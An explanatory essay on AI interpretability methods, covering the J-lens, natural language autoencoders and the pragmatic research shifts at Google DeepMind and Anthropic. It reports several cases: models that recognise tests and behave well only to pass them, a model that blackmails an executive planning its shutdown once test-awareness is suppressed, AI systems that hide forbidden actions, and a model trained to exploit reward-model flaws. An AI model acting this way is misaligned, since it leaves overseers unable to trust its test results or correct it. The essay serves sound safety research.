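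Zhang and McCoy first fitted this formula, followed by a linear transformation, to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-number sequences. When they replaced a network's internal state with the formula's approximation of it, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time, which is strong evidence that the formula captures the information the network uses.

The next test used larger models and sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the representations of models built to encode sentences, and more than 60% in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. It also predicted how a representation changes when one word replaces another about as well as, or better than, comparing real pairs of sentences.

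The experiments suggest that the networks organise sentences into parts, but only on one level. The researchers chose the roles in advance, and every sentence had the same three. In a hierarchy, some fillers would have roles and fillers of their own, as in "the chef whom the actor saw will leave", where a clause describes the subject. The formula allows this in principle, but the experiments did not test it.

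### Separating stored from used hierarchy

Researchers could test whether a language model uses a taxonomy it represents by changing an intermediate step in its processing. They would have to find where the model represents a place's country while it answers a question about the place's continent, and change only that representation. Sakata and colleagues instead changed the representation of the place itself, which may contain its country and continent separately.

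Suppose a model answers that Tokyo is in Asia. Researchers could copy in the country from a question about Paris and leave everything else unchanged. They could also do the reverse, replacing the representation of Tokyo with that of Paris while holding the country at Japan. The two ways of storing the knowledge lead to opposite predictions:

| Intervention | Answer if the model goes through the country | Answer if it looks up the continent separately |
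|---|---|---|
| Change only the country, from Japan to France | Europe | Asia |
| Change Tokyo to Paris, but hold the country at Japan | Asia | Europe |

If the network really uses the country as an intermediate step, changing the country should also affect its answers to other questions in the right way. For example, changing Japan to France should change the answer about Tokyo's currency but not about the city's population. The researchers would need to limit the alignment map, test it on cities they did not use to find it, and repeat the search on networks with random weights.

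Anthropic's experiment with Dallas and Austin was similar to the first intervention, since replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. But the model also seemed to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the result for continents is likely to be mixed too. Causal mediation analysis could then measure how much of the effect goes through the country.

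## Can people understand a whole network from its parts?

A network could have readable neurons and an orderly hierarchy of knowledge and still be too big for anyone to understand. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. These form about 41 billion pairs, and any pair might interact. If the neurons fell into 286 groups of 1,000, with only weak links between groups, the network would be what Simon called near-decomposable. Someone could then study one group by looking at about 500,000 pairs of neurons, and the relations between groups by looking at about 41,000 pairs of groups. Researchers have not yet shown that large language models divide up this way.

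### How complete an explanation has to be

How much of a network people need to understand depends on what they want to know. Explaining a single output requires the least, because only the parts that affected it matter. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This told them something about why the model had answered Austin, without their having to understand how it does unrelated tasks such as writing poems.

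To predict what a network will do on new inputs, people also need to know when a mechanism operates and what could override it. An explanation can still leave out a great deal, and researchers can measure how much the omissions matter by testing its predictions. An explanation that correctly predicts the network's behaviour on 95% of new inputs is good enough for many purposes.

Ruling out a behaviour is much harder, because a single unexamined mechanism could produce it. Suppose 1,000 mechanisms could each cause some dangerous behaviour, and researchers are 99.9% sure that any given one does not. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right about all 1,000 is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

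Testing outputs does not fill this gap. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar inputs. That still allows about 300,000 failures in a billion requests, and real requests may not resemble the tests.

If people understand less than 0.01% of how the most advanced models work, as Hilton estimates, they could therefore still explain particular answers well, but they could not rule much out. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts this limit. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he does not see "a realistic world" in which people understand enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some want. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

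### Two laboratories change their aims

Nanda's team had once hoped to reverse engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, announced that it had moved away from this goal over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. It gave three reasons for changing course when it did:

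- Models had become far more capable, so researchers could study new questions by experiment.
- Progress in ambitious interpretability research, including the team's own, had been disappointing.
- Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments, long written reasoning and models that act on their own.

The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years.

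Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing the activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The researchers were able to correct a misleading test while understanding very little of what was happening inside the model.

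Google DeepMind also listed obstacles to complete reverse engineering, including superposition, errors in how SAEs reconstruct activations, and the extra complexity of models using tools over many steps. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one. Suppose a part adds 3 to the score of the right answer. If researchers remove it and a backup then adds 2.5, the score falls by only 0.5, so the part looks much less important than it was.

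This list is good evidence that existing methods fall far short of full decomposition, but not that full decomposition is impossible. Superposition and SAE errors matter less if people can interpret MLP neurons directly, as studies from late 2026 suggest. Self-repair and long sequences of actions remain problems whichever parts researchers study. The team writes that it "can't rule out" that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment. It calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not want that work to stop.

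Anthropic described a similar change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

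One reason is that models' written reasoning may now reveal less about how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that investigators need to find out what led AI systems, including Claude, to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

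These are reasons to want useful results soon. They would be just as strong if full decomposition were certain to succeed in 20 years, so they are not evidence against it.

The change has critics. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, the reader said, could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, work survives if it beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding.

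Proxy tasks can test understanding, though. In one of the team's examples, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. A complete explanation of the model should do very well on such a task. The critics' concern is more serious for research that will be useful only once it is nearly complete, because such research could fail every proxy task until then.

### The J-lens

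One way to describe a network at a higher level is to list the concepts it is working with, without explaining how its neurons compute them. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, does this by looking for words the model is ready to output, even if it never outputs them.

The method asks how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the residual stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. It averages the answer over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

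J = average of (change in the final residual stream / small change at this layer)

J is a table of numbers, one table per layer. To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J and then by W, the table that the model itself uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for every word:

word scores = W × J × h

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and W × J gave "spider" the weights (0.5, 2) and "ant" the weights (2, 0.5). An activation of (1, 3) would then score 6.5 for "spider" and 3.5 for "ant". In a question about legs, the same activation might raise the score of "8". Averaging over 1,000 varied prompts matters because it cancels out most such effects.

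Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else the same. If the amounts were 4 and 1, they became 1 and 4. The model then answered "6".

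On 50 questions of this kind, swaps with randomly chosen alternatives produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's total depth, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number.

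A further test split the representation of each hidden step into the part that a few J-lens directions could describe and the rest. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the representation. Swapping only this part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest did so on 28%. When the team held the J-lens part at its original value, swapping the rest changed the answer as predicted on only 6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions for this kind of reasoning.

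The team also replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the predicted answer, rising to 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swaps. The model can therefore use one representation for several purposes. But the prompts named the country, so the test does not show whether a model works out a city's continent from its country.

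Much of a model's processing does not depend on these directions. When the team swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one in questions about a Spanish passage, the model gave French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice tests. The J-lens therefore gives a short description of only one kind of processing in the network.

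### How the J-lens can mislead

The most serious limitation for safety is that a harmful behaviour could bypass these directions. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this might happen if training had reinforced the behaviour until it became automatic. Finding no sign of the behaviour in these directions therefore does not rule it out.

The basic J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a list with "actor", "chef" and "see" may not show who saw whom. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly meaningless. This may be because the model has not yet formed such concepts, or because the method cannot find them.

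Some errors come from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy measurements from a few positions in the text corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into groups, computes a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* cautions that the space these directions describe "is not the same thing" as the space in which the model reasons, though the hope is that it is a good approximation.

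The J-lens can still show that a test result is misleading. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers suppressed the directions for these words and related ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Google DeepMind points out, however, that such a result is difficult to distinguish from a side effect of the intervention.

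### Translating activations into text

Researchers still have to interpret the results that SAEs and attribution graphs produce. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point and introduces a method whose output is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

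A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the activation as ĥ. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖²

The team reports the share of the variation in the activations that survives the translation:

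score = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if the two errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 0.7. Before this training, both copies learn from summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure does not reward the text for being true. The two copies could even develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that no human reader would notice. To check for such a code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so there was little sign of one.

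The team then tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. They returned to the couplet in which a Claude model plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team added the difference between them to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. But the edited text contained "mouse", so adding the difference might simply have made that word more likely.

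A second experiment avoids this problem. The instructions asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did mention it. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common. A change in a random direction had less effect.

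This is better evidence because the edit concerned the model's reason for its answer, not the answer itself. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to appear in the public version of the model.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that does not appear in it. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. Readers can check claims about the passage against its text, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was representing.

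The descriptions can also miss information. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The team read descriptions at 50 random tokens per response, and these descriptions revealed the suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

### Explanations that people cannot check

If one AI system explains another, people may end up with two systems they do not understand. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers first had other AIs map features because there were far too many combinations of neurons for people to map. Using a verbaliser means relying on AI much more, since the verbaliser is as big as the model it describes.

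An AI-written explanation does make a network less opaque when people can confirm it in some other way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so people no longer had to trust the verbaliser to accept the explanation.

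Without such a check, much of the opacity moves from the network to the verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement, and that the verbaliser might add its own inferences. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the verbaliser "can hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor".

Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which it had learned about from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this hidden motive without access to the training data, and some descriptions named the Oxford study. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of this model, so it already had some knowledge of the study. The result shows that the method can reveal what a model has learned, which is very useful in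 an investigation, but it is weaker evidence that the particular activations contained everything in the descriptions.

A good reconstruction score is not conclusive, because the reconstructor is also opaque. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and the missing part could be important. A stricter test replaces the real activation in the original model with the reconstructed one. When the team did this with the edited description of the couplet, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same test worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where earlier research had identified the layer that held the plan.

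The descriptions also add up to too much text for people to read. Each activation gets a description of about 500 tokens, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens would produce 5 million tokens of description for a single layer. Reading them would take about 250 hours, assuming four tokens for every three words and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that AI agents could search and summarise the descriptions, but people would then depend on another opaque system.

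AI-written explanations therefore seem most useful for accounting for particular outputs and suggesting predictions, because people can test both. People could use them to rule out a behaviour only if they trusted that the explaining system had left out nothing important. The network would still be essentially opaque by Humphreys's definition, because someone who reads a summary does not know every step.

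### Concepts that people do not have

The J-lens and natural language autoencoders describe activations in existing words. But a network might rely on a concept that nobody has a word for, especially in science, where people use networks to make discoveries.

Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt. Krenn would find this unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

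A chess study gives some reason for hope. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wanted to find out whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system. Kim drew on the "zone of proximal development", a teaching term for what learners cannot yet do alone but can do with help. Grandmasters worked on puzzles whose positions illustrated AlphaZero's concepts, without a verbal explanation.

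The grandmasters became better at solving the puzzles. Their comments also suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it was hard to judge how complete that understanding was. The study suggests that people can learn a concept from a network even if nobody has put it into words. But better puzzle scores alone do not show understanding, because a player can learn to find the right move without being able to say why it is right. Learning some of AlphaZero's concepts also does not explain how its network computes them.

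It is unclear whether the method would work outside chess. Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they could not fully explain their methods to colleagues. A physicist who had learned to recognise correct solutions in this way would still lack the derivation from first principles that Krenn wants.

Krenn argues that tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could help break such solutions into manageable chunks. That would work for solutions whose parts people can follow more or less separately, which was also Simon's condition for understanding a complex system. If every part depended strongly on all the others, people might understand each chunk and still not see why the whole solution works.
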